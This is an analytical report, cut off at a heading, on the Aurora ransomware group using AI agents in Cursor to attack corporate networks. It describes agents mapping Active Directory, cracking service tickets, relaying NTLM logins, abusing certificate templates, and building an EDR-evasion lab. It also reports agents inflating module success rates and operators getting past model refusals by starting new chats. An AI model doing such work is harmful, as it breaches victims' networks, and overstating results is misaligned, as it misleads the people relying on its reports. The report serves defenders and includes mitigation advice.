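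Sometimes the operator only asked what rights a certain user had. This is hard to answer because users get rights through groups, which can belong to other groups. Suppose a clerk belongs to a group that can reset the password of the account that runs the accounting software. That account is an administrator on one server, where a domain administrator is logged in. None of these facts looks alarming alone, but together they give the clerk's account a route to control of the whole domain. Security testers and criminals both use a public program that collects such relationships and searches them for routes. The Aurora operators had the agent run the program's collector.

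Markovic writes that the agents also searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords people had left there. Attackers did this long before AI, usually with programs that look for fixed words or patterns. A language model is probably better at searching untidy material, such as a handover note that describes a password without using the word "password".

One operator asked the agent to find the victim's backup servers, storage devices and virtualisation systems. CloudSEK calls a compromised backup system a sign that encryption is imminent.

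### Cracking passwords

In another chat, the agent wrote, "Let's try to crack these hashes." Reuters does not report where the hashes came from, but CloudSEK found that the operator used one method of collecting crackable material against every victim.

The method abuses the tickets that Active Directory issues. When an employee opens a program such as payroll, a domain controller issues a ticket for it and encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the program. Any employee can request this ticket, even one who isn't allowed to use the program. An attacker can copy the ticket to another machine and guess passwords there, checking whether each one decrypts it. The guesses never lock the account because the company sees only the original request, which looks ordinary.

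An attacker who guesses the password correctly gets the program's account. Attackers want these accounts because many have broad rights and a password that someone chose years ago. The operator also used a related attack on accounts where an administrator had turned off one of the usual login checks.

Whether cracking works depends mostly on the password. If the attacker's computer can test a billion guesses per second, it can try all of the roughly 209 billion (26⁸) strings of eight lower-case letters in about three and a half minutes, but trying every string of sixteen letters would take about 1.4 million years. The agent could choose a better word list or fix a badly formatted file, but it could not crack a long random password.

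### Relaying logins

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent also attempted relay attacks, which need no password. These attacks exploit NTLM, an old Windows login method that many networks still accept. With NTLM, a server sends a random number, and the computer logging in sends back an answer calculated from that number and its password, so the password never crosses the network.

An attacker can exploit this login method because the server may not check who delivers the answer. The attacker gets one of the company's computers to start logging in to the attacker's machine, then opens a connection to a real server. The attacker passes the server's number to the computer and the computer's answer back to the server. The server then accepts the attacker as that computer, even though the attacker couldn't have worked out the answer alone.

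The agent tried to trigger these logins through Windows functions that make one machine contact another, including one meant for printing. A successful relay gives the attacker a session with the rights of the computer that logged in. If that computer is a domain controller, the attacker may be able to use the session to take over the domain.

### Abusing the certificate system

Many companies run a service that issues digital certificates, files that prove the identity of a person or machine. Windows can accept a certificate in place of a password. Administrators set up templates that determine who may request each type of certificate and what it can be used for.

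A carelessly configured certificate template can let requesters choose the name on the certificate. Anyone with an ordinary employee account can then request one in a domain administrator's name, and the service will issue it without checking that the name is theirs. The certificate lets an attacker log in as the administrator, and it can keep working after the administrator changes the password. An attacker can also get a certificate by relaying a computer's login to the certificate service and requesting one in that computer's name.

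The operator seems to have relied on the agent for planning most when attacking certificate systems. CloudSEK found a full plan for one such attack, written in Russian with Cursor's help. In some networks, the operator found and tried to exploit a template that could produce a domain administrator's certificate.

### Using old flaws

CloudSEK also found that the operator repeatedly exploited computers running unsupported versions of Windows. On one target, the operator created an account through EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft fixed in 2017. The operator had written scripts for a newer flaw, fixed in 2021, that let an ordinary user impersonate a domain controller by renaming a computer's account. CloudSEK does not report whether the agent took part in either attack.

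In one such case, according to Reuters, the agent found a vulnerable computer in Teckentrup's network, recommended a well-known hacking tool, and rated the chance of success "VERY HIGH". Reuters does not report whether the attack worked. The model wrote this rating without calculating a probability from earlier attacks, and the agent's general record gives little reason to trust it.

### The operator's rules against attracting attention

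The operators let the agent act freely in some respects, but *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* lists three actions they explicitly prohibited, each of which could have alerted the victim.

One technique was DCSync, which abuses the way domain controllers copy records to one another to keep them identical. An attacker with enough rights can pretend to be a domain controller and ask a real one for password data. This can yield the hash of every password in the company, but security software often monitors for it because an employee's laptop wouldn't normally make such a request.

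The agent also had to avoid locking anyone out of their account. Active Directory can lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a locked-out employee tends to call the IT department. CloudSEK found that the operator routinely retrieved each victim's password policy, which normally includes the number of wrong guesses allowed.

The remaining rule prohibited creating new computer objects, the entries Active Directory uses to track machines. Some attacks require a computer account that the attacker controls, and creating one is often the easiest way to get it. But the new entry stays in the directory, where an administrator may wonder which machine it belongs to.

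Someone who writes such rules probably knows how these attacks work and which of them defenders look for. The operator's own scripts and the rebuilt FortiOS toolkit also suggest a fair amount of skill. But the operator could have copied the rules from a manual or had an AI model write them, so they don't prove long experience. The operator also carelessly left the whole home directory open to the internet.

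CloudSEK's findings suggest that the prohibitions applied to the agent more than to the operator. The operator's relay tools included a variant that achieved much the same result as DCSync. At one food company, the operator had extracted the key that Active Directory uses to protect login tickets, which attackers often obtain through DCSync. The operator may have wanted to choose when to take the riskiest steps, or may have applied different rules to different victims.

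An instruction that Sophos recovered suggests why an operator might not leave these choices to an agent. The operator told the agent to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and to try "less noisy" methods. The wording implies that the agent had already been guessing them, which is conspicuous because these are the most closely watched accounts in a company. A model trained to complete a task may not try hard to stay unnoticed unless the user asks it to.

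### How the operator and the agent divided the work

The table combines the published accounts, so it describes the usual pattern and not any one victim.

| Stage | What the operator did | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Obtained credentials or opened a route | No reported part |
| Connection | Supplied the credentials or the tunnel | Set up the software and connected |
| Mapping | Set the target, and sometimes named the tool | Scanned the network, read Active Directory and reported users' rights |
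| Search for passwords | Set the goal | Searched shared folders, documents and backups |
| Gaining privileges | Set goals and limits, and chose between options | Drafted plans, ran attacks and revised failed commands |
| Moving to other computers | Gave little guidance, according to Sophos | Moved from machine to machine |
| Data theft | Packed the files and copied them out | No reported part |
| Encryption | Deployed the ransomware | No reported part |

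The agent entered most of the commands in the middle stages, but it is less clear who decided what to do. When a command failed, the agent sometimes offered a numbered list of alternatives suited to that network, and the operator only had to pick one. The lists in the log don't show whether the operator was an expert saving time or a novice picking the first option and hoping it worked.

Detailed instructions do not always show human expertise. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the operators sometimes told the agent to follow a "previously generated attack plan". If Cursor had drafted that plan, as it did for the certificate attack, it was carrying out its own proposal with the operators' approval.

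The researchers also differ on how independently the agents worked. Sophos found that the agents moved through networks with little human input, whereas Gambit calls the attacks semi-automated. CloudSEK describes unusually long exchanges in the sessions it recovered. The accounts may differ partly because each firm had different files, and Sophos's include later work with other models. Long exchanges are also hard to interpret, since they could mean that the agent was useful or that it kept getting stuck.

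### How often the agent failed

Gambit describes a less capable agent than the headlines did. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, its researchers wrote that most commands "failed to achieve the stated objective on the first attempt". Some tasks succeeded after several revisions, and others ended with only a report of what the agent had tried.

The quoted passage gives no figure more precise than "most", which refers to first attempts at individual commands. It does not mean that most tasks failed, since a task that succeeded on the fifth command would count as four failures and one success. The published accounts don't give the share of tasks the agent completed or how much help it needed, both of which would help in judging how useful it was.

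There is also no human figure to compare it with. Skilled testers mistype commands, find that a server has already been patched, and spend hours on ideas that don't work. An agent that fails often but retries within seconds could still be faster than a person who fails less.

The failures had different causes. Some attacks fail because the victim has fixed the vulnerability, and retrying will not help. Others fail because of a wrong setting, which an agent can often correct. CloudSEK describes a certificate attack that stopped because of a fault in the operator's own DNS, the service that translates computer names into network addresses. CloudSEK does not report whether Cursor was running that attack. The victim's certificate system was still vulnerable, so the company was lucky that the attack failed.

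Each failed login or rejected request can leave an entry in the victim's logs, so a company that watches those logs has more chances to notice an agent that needs ten attempts than a person who needs two. Nobody has reported whether any of Aurora's victims noticed the agent this way.

Failed commands sometimes caused the whole attack to fail. Antipov writes that some attempts against Gambit's ten targets failed, and warns against counting all ten as successful break-ins.

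### Whether the agent made the attackers faster

Gambit's Eyal Sela told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" by sparing the attackers manual work. A later report, *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, leaves out the "probably", which makes the estimate sound firmer. Antipov credits the figure to a different Gambit executive, Curtis Simpson, but adds that it is an expert's judgement and not an exact measurement.

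The estimate can also refer to either working speed or time saved. If the operator works 30 to 50 percent faster with the agent, a job that would take ten hours without it takes about 6.7 to 7.7 hours. If the agent cuts the time by 30 to 50 percent, the same job takes 5 to 7 hours. Sela's words fit the first reading better, but people often say "50 percent faster" when they mean half the time.

The percentage of time saved over a whole attack would be smaller if the agent only helped with part of it. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours, 10 of them on the stages the agent took over. Cutting those 10 hours to 7 or 5 would reduce the total to 37 or 35 hours, a saving of 7.5 or 12.5 percent.

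However, the operator may care more about how much attention an attack needs than how long it takes. If an agent can work through a list of computers while the operator attends to another victim, one person could attack more companies at once, even if each job takes just as long. Sela's explanation, that the agent let the hackers skip manual steps, is at least as much about saving attention as about speed.

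A proper measurement would compare similar operators on similar networks with and without the agent. CloudSEK's record might allow a rough comparison, because it has timestamps and covers work both with and without Cursor. But the networks differed in size and how well they were defended, and the operator may have used Cursor mainly on difficult networks. Sela had read the chats and knows how long such work usually takes, so the estimate is a reasonable guess, but it is not a measurement of AI's effect on ransomware attacks.

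### How much the break-ins depended on the agent

Reuters could not independently establish how far Cursor's help made the break-ins possible, and Gambit acknowledges that the agent's exact role in each break-in is uncertain.

Aurora could probably have managed without the Cursor agent. The operators already had access, the techniques were well known, and public tools existed for most of the techniques. CloudSEK found the same routine across the affiliate's victims, whether or not Cursor was used. For operators with these skills, the agent seems to have sped up the work more than it added new abilities.

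The best evidence for a larger role comes from Sophos, which found that agents had gained domain-level control in some networks with little human input. Sophos also argues that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. But even in those networks, we can't tell from a chat log whether the operator would have failed, given up or just taken longer without the agent. I would guess that the agent mostly saved labour, and that in a few networks it may have let the operator succeed where they would otherwise have moved on to an easier victim.

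### Defences against these techniques

The agent used known weaknesses, so the defences are mostly familiar. Sophos recommends updating internet-facing devices and requiring a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. An attacker could then no longer connect to the VPN with only a stolen password, but the second proof would not close a tunnel that an attacker had already opened.

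CloudSEK's advice addresses the later stages. Long passwords for the accounts that run programs make offline guessing impractical, and Windows can manage many of these passwords automatically. Companies can hinder relaying by making servers require signed messages and by tying each login to the connection it arrives on. They should check every certificate template for the mistakes described above and, where a template must let requesters choose the name on the certificate, have a manager approve each request. They should also retire or isolate old Windows machines, and give backup systems separate passwords and their own part of the network.

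CloudSEK advises changing the password behind Active Directory's login tickets twice if an intruder may have controlled the domain. Active Directory also keeps the previous password, so after only one change, an intruder who had copied the old one could still forge tickets.

Sophos also stresses a quick response to alerts from EDR, the software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack.

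## What happened to the victims

None of the six companies Reuters identified answered its requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's version of the story (2026). Christeyns later published its own account. Aurora named Bayou Title on its leak site and described the stolen files at length. Much less is known about the other four companies.

### Christeyns

Christeyns, a Belgian maker of cleaning products, says in its *Statement regarding recent reporting on May 2026 cyber incident* that an attacker used compromised login credentials to get into part of its IT systems in mid-May. Its security monitoring detected the activity, and staff ended the access, blocked the accounts involved and changed their passwords. Outside specialists then investigated and, according to the company, found no evidence that the attacker had taken data or run ransomware. Christeyns also says that its business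 continued without disruption, and that it received no ransom demand and paid no ransom.

This account fits the other evidence. Aurora's operators usually started with stolen credentials, and mid-May falls within the period of the logged chats. The company has an interest in playing down the damage, and investigators could find "no evidence" of theft because their records were incomplete. But lying about a ransom demand or a shutdown would be risky, because employees would know and Aurora could embarrass the company by publishing its files. No published account describes such a release.

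In its statement, Christeyns doesn't say what set off the alarm or how long the attacker had been inside before anyone noticed. The agent's many failed commands could have triggered the alarm, but so could a login from an unfamiliar address. The company says it suffered a break-in but not a ransomware attack, so at least one of Reuters's seven cases seems to have ended before the extortion began.

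### Bayou Title

Bayou Title faced the best-documented extortion attempt of the six, although most of the documentation comes from the criminals. The company insures home buyers and lenders against unknown claims on a property, and handles closings, when money and ownership change hands. Its files therefore contain sensitive details about people who may have dealt with it only once, years ago.

Ransomware.live's *Bayou Title, Inc* (2026) reproduces Aurora's description of the stolen data, which supposedly covers 2004 to 2026. Aurora claims to have 70,000 to more than 100,000 Social Security numbers, along with names, addresses and the amounts received from property sales. It also claims to have employees' bank details, wills, login details for local government websites, 103 gigabytes of property ownership records and 44 gigabytes of complete closing files.

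No outside party has publicly verified these claims, and the number of Social Security numbers looks high. Aurora says the numbers come mainly from tax worksheets for property sales from 2018 to 2020. According to an older description of the company recorded by Ransomware.live (2023), it had handled more than 70,000 closings since 1999. That is an average of about 3,000 a year, or 9,000 in three years, so each sale would need about eight sellers to produce 70,000 numbers. Aurora has good reason to exaggerate, because it wants to frighten the victim into paying, but this estimate doesn't prove that it did. The description may have been out of date, and some of the numbers may come from other tax forms.

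The older entry also shows that Bayou Title had already appeared on a leak site in March 2023. The group responsible was apparently Black Basta, another ransomware gang. If a customer's details now turn up in a fraud, it could be hard to tell which theft they came from. But files from 2024 or later could not have come from the 2023 attack.

Ransomware.live gives 29 April 2026 as both the date it found Aurora's listing for Bayou Title and the estimated date of the attack. The break-in must have happened earlier, because someone had already copied and sorted the files by then. The logged chats begin on 8 April, so if the agent worked in Bayou Title's network before the listing, as seems likely, its first logged session there came no more than three weeks before the public threat.

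Lawyers reacted within a day. *Bayou Title Data Breach?* (2026), a page on the website ClassAction.org, asked customers and employees dating back to 2004 to come forward for a possible class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. On 5 May the page still said the company had not confirmed the attack. ClassActionU, a similar site, told readers to watch for tax fraud, saying the attackers had breached tax forms and payroll information. It presented the theft as fact, although the public evidence for those details was the criminals' own description.

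No breach notice from Bayou Title or lawsuit over the attack seems to have become public by early December. US states generally require companies to notify people whose Social Security numbers have been stolen. The company may have found no such theft, or it may have sent letters that no one has reported publicly.

The listing suggests that Bayou Title had not paid by 29 April, since ransomware groups usually list victims who refuse. It doesn't show that Aurora encrypted the company's computers, because a group can demand money over stolen data alone.

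### The other four companies

At Teckentrup, the agent found a vulnerable machine and recommended a tool for attacking it, but it is unknown whether the attack worked or whether anyone copied or encrypted the company's files. Teckentrup does not appear to have published a statement since.

The chats show a successful VPN connection to the Argentine pharmaceutical distributor, and the Reuters text in Ya Libnan describes this as a breach. The published excerpts do not cover what the operator did next.

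Even less is public about the Helideck Certification Agency in Scotland and the Italian manufacturer. Reuters used the chats to identify both as victims but quoted nothing from their networks. Nothing published suggests that the attacker reached or altered any safety records at the agency, which vets helicopter landing sites. The agency does not appear to have made a public statement.

Reuters did not name the Argentine and Italian companies, so outsiders can't look for their breach notices or check whether they are on Aurora's leak site. Reuters wrote only that "at least one" of the victims was on the site.

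CloudSEK's record of one affiliate better shows how much damage such a break-in can do, although it describes most victims only by industry. The affiliate stole the most data from a maker of consumer or luxury goods, along with the private key to a certificate covering all of that company's web addresses under one domain. Until the company replaces the certificate, someone with the key could run a convincing copy of any of those websites. The break-in at a professional or financial services firm also exposed the firm's clients. Some of these victims may be among Reuters's six, but CloudSEK's descriptions are too general to confirm this.

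### How the encryption program affects a company

Encryption followed the agent's work in at least one case. Vali Cyber describes an attack in which the operator used Cursor to explore a network, found the servers that ran the company's virtual machines, and then deployed the encryption program manually. Vali Cyber does not name the victim and dates the attack to August, well after the logged chats end, perhaps because the security firms published their findings then. CloudSEK also found that the affiliate deployed the program personally. The agent may have helped the operator find what to encrypt, but no published evidence shows that it started the encryption.

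On an ordinary Windows computer, the program first removes the easy ways to recover. It deletes the snapshots that Windows keeps, changes the space reserved for new ones, and turns off System Restore, which returns Windows to an earlier state. These steps only affect copies on the same machine, so a backup stored elsewhere survives unless the attackers reach it too. This is probably why the operator told the agent to look for backup servers.

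The version of the ransomware for virtual machines stops the machines first, because a running machine keeps its disk file open and changes it, which makes the file harder to encrypt. It then encrypts each machine's disks, settings and saved memory.

A company that runs its email, accounts and customer database as virtual machines on the same server would lose all of them at once. The program does not alter the server's own system files, so the server should still work. An administrator who logs in through its command line sees the ransom note as the login greeting.

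The program can also save time by encrypting only part of each file. By default, it chooses the proportion according to the file's size. If the program processed 200 megabytes per second, encrypting all of a 500-gigabyte virtual disk would take about 42 minutes, but encrypting a tenth of it would take about four. The disk would usually still be unusable, because the encrypted tenth is scattered through the data and the structures that the computer needs to read it. Specialists can sometimes salvage individual files from a partly encrypted disk, but a company can't run its business on those files alone.

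According to Vali Cyber, the program encrypts files with ChaCha20, a fast method that uses the same key to lock and unlock them. It then encrypts that key with RSA, a slower method that locks with a public key and unlocks with a private one. The program needs only the public key, so the attackers can keep the private key to themselves. A victim who takes the program apart would therefore not find a way to unlock the files.

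The encryption also depends on random numbers, because a victim who could predict how the program chose a file's key might be able to work out the key. The version for virtual machines checks whether the server has enough randomness and records a warning if it doesn't. CloudSEK recovered a key from the program and used it to read a ransom negotiation, but doesn't report being able to unlock any victim's files. Companies without a surviving backup therefore have little choice but to rebuild their systems or negotiate.

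### Ransom payments

The finished negotiation that CloudSEK read followed the pattern reported for Aurora's other negotiations. Aurora made an opening demand and threatened to publish the data after a deadline. The two sides agreed on a settlement, and Aurora discouraged further contact once the victim had committed to paying. CloudSEK hasn't published the settlement amount, and the 7 bitcoin in the wallet the operator named for payment may have come from more than one victim.

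TRM Labs also examined Aurora's wider blockchain activity, which brought the total to two confirmed and two probable payments from victims. The payments began on separate paths, but many of the paths later met at two large clusters of addresses, passed through several more layers, and ended at a few points where the criminals could exchange the bitcoin for ordinary money. The firms had high to moderate confidence in the links.

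One payment took a different route, which CloudSEK calls a peeling chain. The sender moves a small part of the money to one address and the rest to another, then repeatedly splits the remainder the same way. Investigators must follow the long trail of transactions one at a time. The chain led to a cash-out point without passing through either cluster.

The converging paths don't necessarily mean that the same people owned the money, because two criminals who use the same money launderer could leave a similar pattern. A shared launderer could also explain why money from both sides of a split sometimes arrived at the same place, even if nobody deliberately pooled it.

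The ransom splits ranged from 21/79 to 46/54. CloudSEK doesn't state which side of each split was the affiliate's.

None of these payments has been tied to the seven companies in Reuters's count. CloudSEK says it will never name the victim whose negotiation it read. Christeyns denies paying, and the leak-site listing suggests that Bayou Title had not paid by late April. There is no public information on whether the others paid. A search of Aurora's wider finances turned up the additional payments, so they could easily have come from attacks carried out without an AI agent.

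### Why leak sites undercount attacks

CloudSEK estimates that Aurora publicly extorted about one in five of the affiliate's confirmed victims, so the leak site omits most of them. If all four listed companies are among the 17 organisations where the affiliate had domain-level or interactive access, as CloudSEK's summary suggests, Aurora listed nearly a quarter of those 17.

Payment and delay explain why some victims are not named on the leak site. Others may be missing because defenders removed the intruder before the group had anything to use for extortion, as happened at Christeyns if the company's account is right. Leak sites don't list attacks stopped this way, so they tend to make attackers look more consistently successful than they are.

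The listings are also advertisements, written to put pressure on victims. RansomLook, another leak-site tracker, records Aurora's descriptions of its August victims. Aurora claimed to have medical leave records and drug test results from a US maker of home furnishings, and the secret colour recipes of an Austrian jeweller. It also claimed to have 268 gigabytes of data, in about 124,000 files, from a German planning firm. A victim's managers, staff and customers can see from these details what they stand to lose, but trackers copy the claims without checking them.

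Aurora's total number of victims is probably well above the 55 named on its leak site in late October, but we can't tell by how much from CloudSEK's figures. Its rate of one in five victims listed would imply about 275 break-ins. However, that rate comes from a single affiliate, whose "compromised" organisations include some where only a working password is documented. The rate also dates from August, and Aurora may have listed more of the same victims since then.

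## The group's malware testing and its change of AI models

To keep victims' security software from stopping their tools, attackers can buy EDR products and test the tools against them in private until the alerts stop. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June 2026, describes how an attacker used Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to help set up a lab for this testing.

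Sophos's software exposed the laboratory because it was one of the products being tested. The software reports to a cloud service where each customer has a separate area. An unfamiliar computer appeared in one customer's area and set off alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Sophos doesn't explain how the attacker connected that computer to the customer's account, but the attacker may have copied the installation files from a company they had already broken into.

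The files led Sophos to a code repository with two main parts, the laboratory and a control panel for exploring a victim's Active Directory. The panel followed a fixed plan. It collected the results of finished tasks, picked the next step from a prewritten list, and sent that step to programs running on other machines. Although the panel looked like the work of an AI agent, Sophos concluded that no language model was choosing the steps.

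### What the agents did in the laboratory

The laboratory had four virtual machines. Three ran Windows: one with Sophos's product, one with a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, and one without any EDR software. The fourth was a Linux server of the kind attackers use to control infected computers.

The unprotected machine served as a control. If a malicious program fails on both the unprotected machine and a protected one, it is probably broken. If it fails only on the protected machine, the security product probably stopped it. Without this comparison, a developer could spend days trying to hide a broken program from security products.

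The attacker gave each AI agent a role. The agent running Claude Opus 4.5 handled the core work and set rules for the others, and a second agent tested tools against the EDR products. Others set up virtual machines, wrote documentation, tested the relay connections under load, and worked on the attacker's precautions against discovery. The agents recorded code changes and problems in the shared repository through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

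Much of the material came from the detailed accounts of attack methods that security companies publish to help others protect themselves. Sophos found signs that the attacker had drawn on research by Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and Bishop Fox. The agents had written instructions to read such articles, pick out the methods, and match each one to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They then had to work out what a test would require, prepare the machines, run the test and report the result. People reviewed the work, and the cycle began again with a revised version.

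A generator program produced the files for these tests by wrapping a piece of malware in different layers of disguise. The attacker used it to develop nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques.

Sophos writes that AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks but played a fairly limited role in developing this malware. The agents mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments. Someone still had to design the laboratory, divide up the jobs and judge the results, so this case is better evidence that AI can speed up a capable developer than that it can replace one.

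Finds like this seem to be rare. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. It added four cases from other investigations, including a "Cursor-assisted detection-evasion case" that presumably refers to this laboratory.

### Why the success rates are doubtful

The agents at first reported a high failure rate. After several rounds of revision, the laboratory's documentation described the modules as almost always getting past the EDR products. Sophos compared these claims with the recorded test output and found that it did not necessarily support them. Rafe Pilling of Sophos told Help Net Security that hallucination, a language model's tendency to state things that are false, had probably contributed, but that the company lacked the data to explain the whole discrepancy.

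Alerts about files in a test folder started the investigation, so at least some of the files were detected. Those files may have been early versions that the attacker later improved. An EDR product can also report to its maker without showing anything on the computer it protects, so an agent that checked only the test machine could have recorded a success while Sophos was receiving an alert.

Repeated testing can also inflate a success rate even if every result is real. If a module has a one-in-ten chance of escaping detection on each attempt and the agent tries it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the documentation then counts every module that worked at least once as successful, unreliable tools will look excellent. There is no evidence that the laboratory counted its results this way, but readers can't rule it out from a summary that omits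 the number of attempts.

The mistake could lead the attacker to use a tool in a victim's network believing that it was undetectable. The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules, but nobody outside it has shown how many would work against a company with up-to-date protection.

### Whether the laboratory belonged to Aurora

Sophos did not name the group in June. Its report connected the laboratory to known ransomware and data theft operations, and Pilling told Help Net Security that the company could not say more because of active investigations. Pilling said that the group was attacking organisations around the world, including in the United States, which fits Aurora but also many other ransomware groups.

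Sophos made the connection to Aurora public in the autumn. Its index of investigations, *Threat Research*, lists the later investigation as "AI used in Aur0ra ransomware testing and execution". Markovic reports that Sophos calls the group GOLD OGRE, using GOLD for groups that attack for money. Sophos is highly confident that the group used AI when testing its tools against EDR products and later passed similar technology to associates for Aurora attacks.

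Sophos was very probably referring to the testing in the June laboratory. The two accounts match in purpose, the use of Cursor and Anthropic's models, the Russian-language material and the red-team cover story. However, Markovic's article doesn't mention the laboratory directly, and the stated confidence applies to the group's use of AI for testing, which is a slightly broader claim than that the group owned those four machines.

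The files described in CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* (2026) differ from the laboratory's in some respects. The laboratory's test programs were mostly written in Rust and Go, while both versions of Aurora's encryption program were written in Zig, a programming language much less common in ransomware. This difference matters little, because the laboratory was working on ways to hide and deliver malware, which is separate from the encryption program. The two sets of files also contained different programs for controlling infected computers, so the laboratory and the open server may have belonged to different people. That would be expected if the group developed technology and passed it on to affiliates.

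Each investigator found a private code repository with material in Russian. Comparing the two repositories could show whether the affiliate's tools came from the laboratory, but neither company has published a comparison. It is also unclear what the "similar technology" was. The group could have handed over finished malware, instructions for agents, or a complete Cursor setup.

### What Sophos found in the later attacks

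The Cursor files that Sophos recovered in late August show that the attackers gave the agents VPN logins, relay access, targets and objectives. Markovic reports that the agents then needed little further direction, and that three of the victims whose domains they took control of later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

The three listings are good evidence that the agents were working on real attacks, not only on practice machines. They are weaker evidence of how often the agents succeeded, because Sophos didn't publish the number of networks where agents tried and failed. The three companies may also be among the four listed companies that CloudSEK matched to its affiliate. If so, the two investigations partly describe the same attacks.

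The group or its affiliates may have used two systems during the same months: a panel with fixed options, and agents that chose their own route through a network. The dates of the two Sophos investigations don't establish a steady advance from the first to the second. Gambit's chats show a language model exploring victims' networks in April, well before Sophos published its findings about the laboratory.

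### Why the group added other models

In the attacks in Sophos's later evidence, the group used models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, as well as Composer, Cursor's own coding-agent model. In a passage quoted by Markovic, Sophos writes that the attackers at first used Anthropic's models "almost exclusively" and then introduced the others. Sophos suggests the change may be related to their move from building tools to carrying out intrusions.

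This explanation makes some sense. Developing malware means keeping track of a large body of code over weeks, so a developer may want the most capable model for it. Many steps in an intrusion are short commands with quick results, so a faster or cheaper model may be good enough.

But the change of purpose may not fully explain why the attackers switched models. In the April and May sessions, they were already inside companies' networks, and the model Gambit identified was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If conducting intrusions was enough to make them switch, other models should have been prominent in those sessions too. Gambit may have named only the main model, or the attackers may have switched later for an additional reason.

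Refusals are one possible reason for the change of model. A model is more likely to refuse to attack a named company than to refuse to write code for something described as a red-team framework, so a change of purpose could have led to more refusals, which then led to a change of model. In that case, Sophos's explanation would be right but incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic says it gave its more recent models stronger safeguards, so an operator who moved to a newer Claude model might have met more refusals. Yet refusals were rare in Gambit's chats, and starting a new conversation usually got past them. Session logs could help settle the question if they showed operators taking a refused request straight to another company's model, but Markovic does not report such a pattern.

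Anthropic may also have closed some of the attackers' accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, but no published evidence connects any of them with Aurora. Cursor's customers can use Claude without their own Anthropic account, so a ban would have been more likely to interrupt work done through an Anthropic account than work done in Cursor.

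Cost could matter more in an intrusion than you would expect from the short commands, because an agent's harness normally sends the conversation so far back to the model at each step. If each command and its output add 1,000 words, the model processes a total of 210,000 words over 20 commands but 5.05 million over 100, which is about 24 times as much text for five times as many commands. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the bill rises less steeply, but an agent that needs many attempts can still use up a subscription's allowance. A group that collects ransoms in bitcoin can afford the bill, so reaching a usage limit in the middle of an attack might be a bigger nuisance than the price.

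The simplest explanation may be that the other models were easy to switch to in Cursor. Users can change models from a menu, and Cursor can also select one automatically, so the operators may not have deliberately chosen every model in the files. At least two of the three added models had a connection to Cursor, which made Composer and had been working since April with SpaceX, xAI's owner. If Cursor made these models cheaper or more prominent, all its users, including criminals, would have used them more.

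The apparent change could also come from different people using different models. If the group's developers preferred Claude and the associates who received their technology preferred other models, the combined files would appear to show a change over time even if nobody had switched.

Sophos's wording is suitably cautious, and the published evidence isn't enough to rank these explanations with much confidence. The most likely explanation seems to be that the group's purpose changed and it had easy access to other models, because this doesn't require a wave of refusals or a ban that nobody has reported.

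If an allegation by Anthropic is right, a Moonshot label in a log does not always identify the model that wrote the answer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Nothing suggests that Aurora's requests were among them, and Cursor may have obtained the model another way.

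### How independent the agents were

Sophos's later findings describe more independent agents than Gambit's do. The table sets out the main differences between the published accounts.

| Account | Period in 2026 | Models identified | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, on the laboratory | Published in June | Claude Opus 4.5 | Set the agents' roles and reviewed the tests |
| Gambit, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 8 April to 26 May | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Supplied access, goals and sometimes a plan |
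| CloudSEK | Final weeks of a record that runs from April to July | None named | Planned attacks with the agent in long exchanges |
| Sophos, as reported by Markovic | Files recovered in late August | Composer and models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot | Supplied access and objectives, then gave little direction |

A difference in timing could explain the gap. By summer the operators had more practice at giving instructions, and some of the newly added models may have worked better without supervision. Sophos recovered the files in late August, but Markovic gives no dates for the sessions in them, so some could be as old as Gambit's.

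Different operators could also explain it. Sophos describes a group that shared its technology with associates, and Gambit found a second cluster of activity that it attributed, with only medium confidence, to an Aurora operator. An experienced operator might watch every step, while another might give the agent a goal and leave it to work. The published accounts don't match sessions to individual people, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

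Part of the gap probably comes from what each company chose to describe. Gambit observed that most commands failed at first, while Sophos observed that the agent needed little human input. Both could be true of the same session, for example if the agent ran 40 commands between two messages from the operator and 25 of them failed.

The instructions Sophos obtained also look very similar to the way of working that Gambit described. Operators offered access, named the systems they wanted to find, and told the agent to change its approach when they disliked what it was doing. They ordered it to stop guessing administrators' passwords, which shows that somebody was following the work closely.

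## How Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic responded

Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not reply when Reuters asked them for comment before its 27 August story, according to the full text in Ya Libnan. None of the three seems to have made a public statement about the Aurora attacks by early December. The same seems true of xAI and Moonshot, whose models Sophos found in the group's later work. Markovic's November article on those findings includes no comment from any of the companies.

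The companies may have acted despite their silence. Cursor or Anthropic, for example, could have closed the operators' accounts in May without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic has described in detail only a small number of its 832 bans for cyber misuse. A company may also stay silent because the police have asked it to, or because it keeps customers' records confidential.

### What the companies have published since

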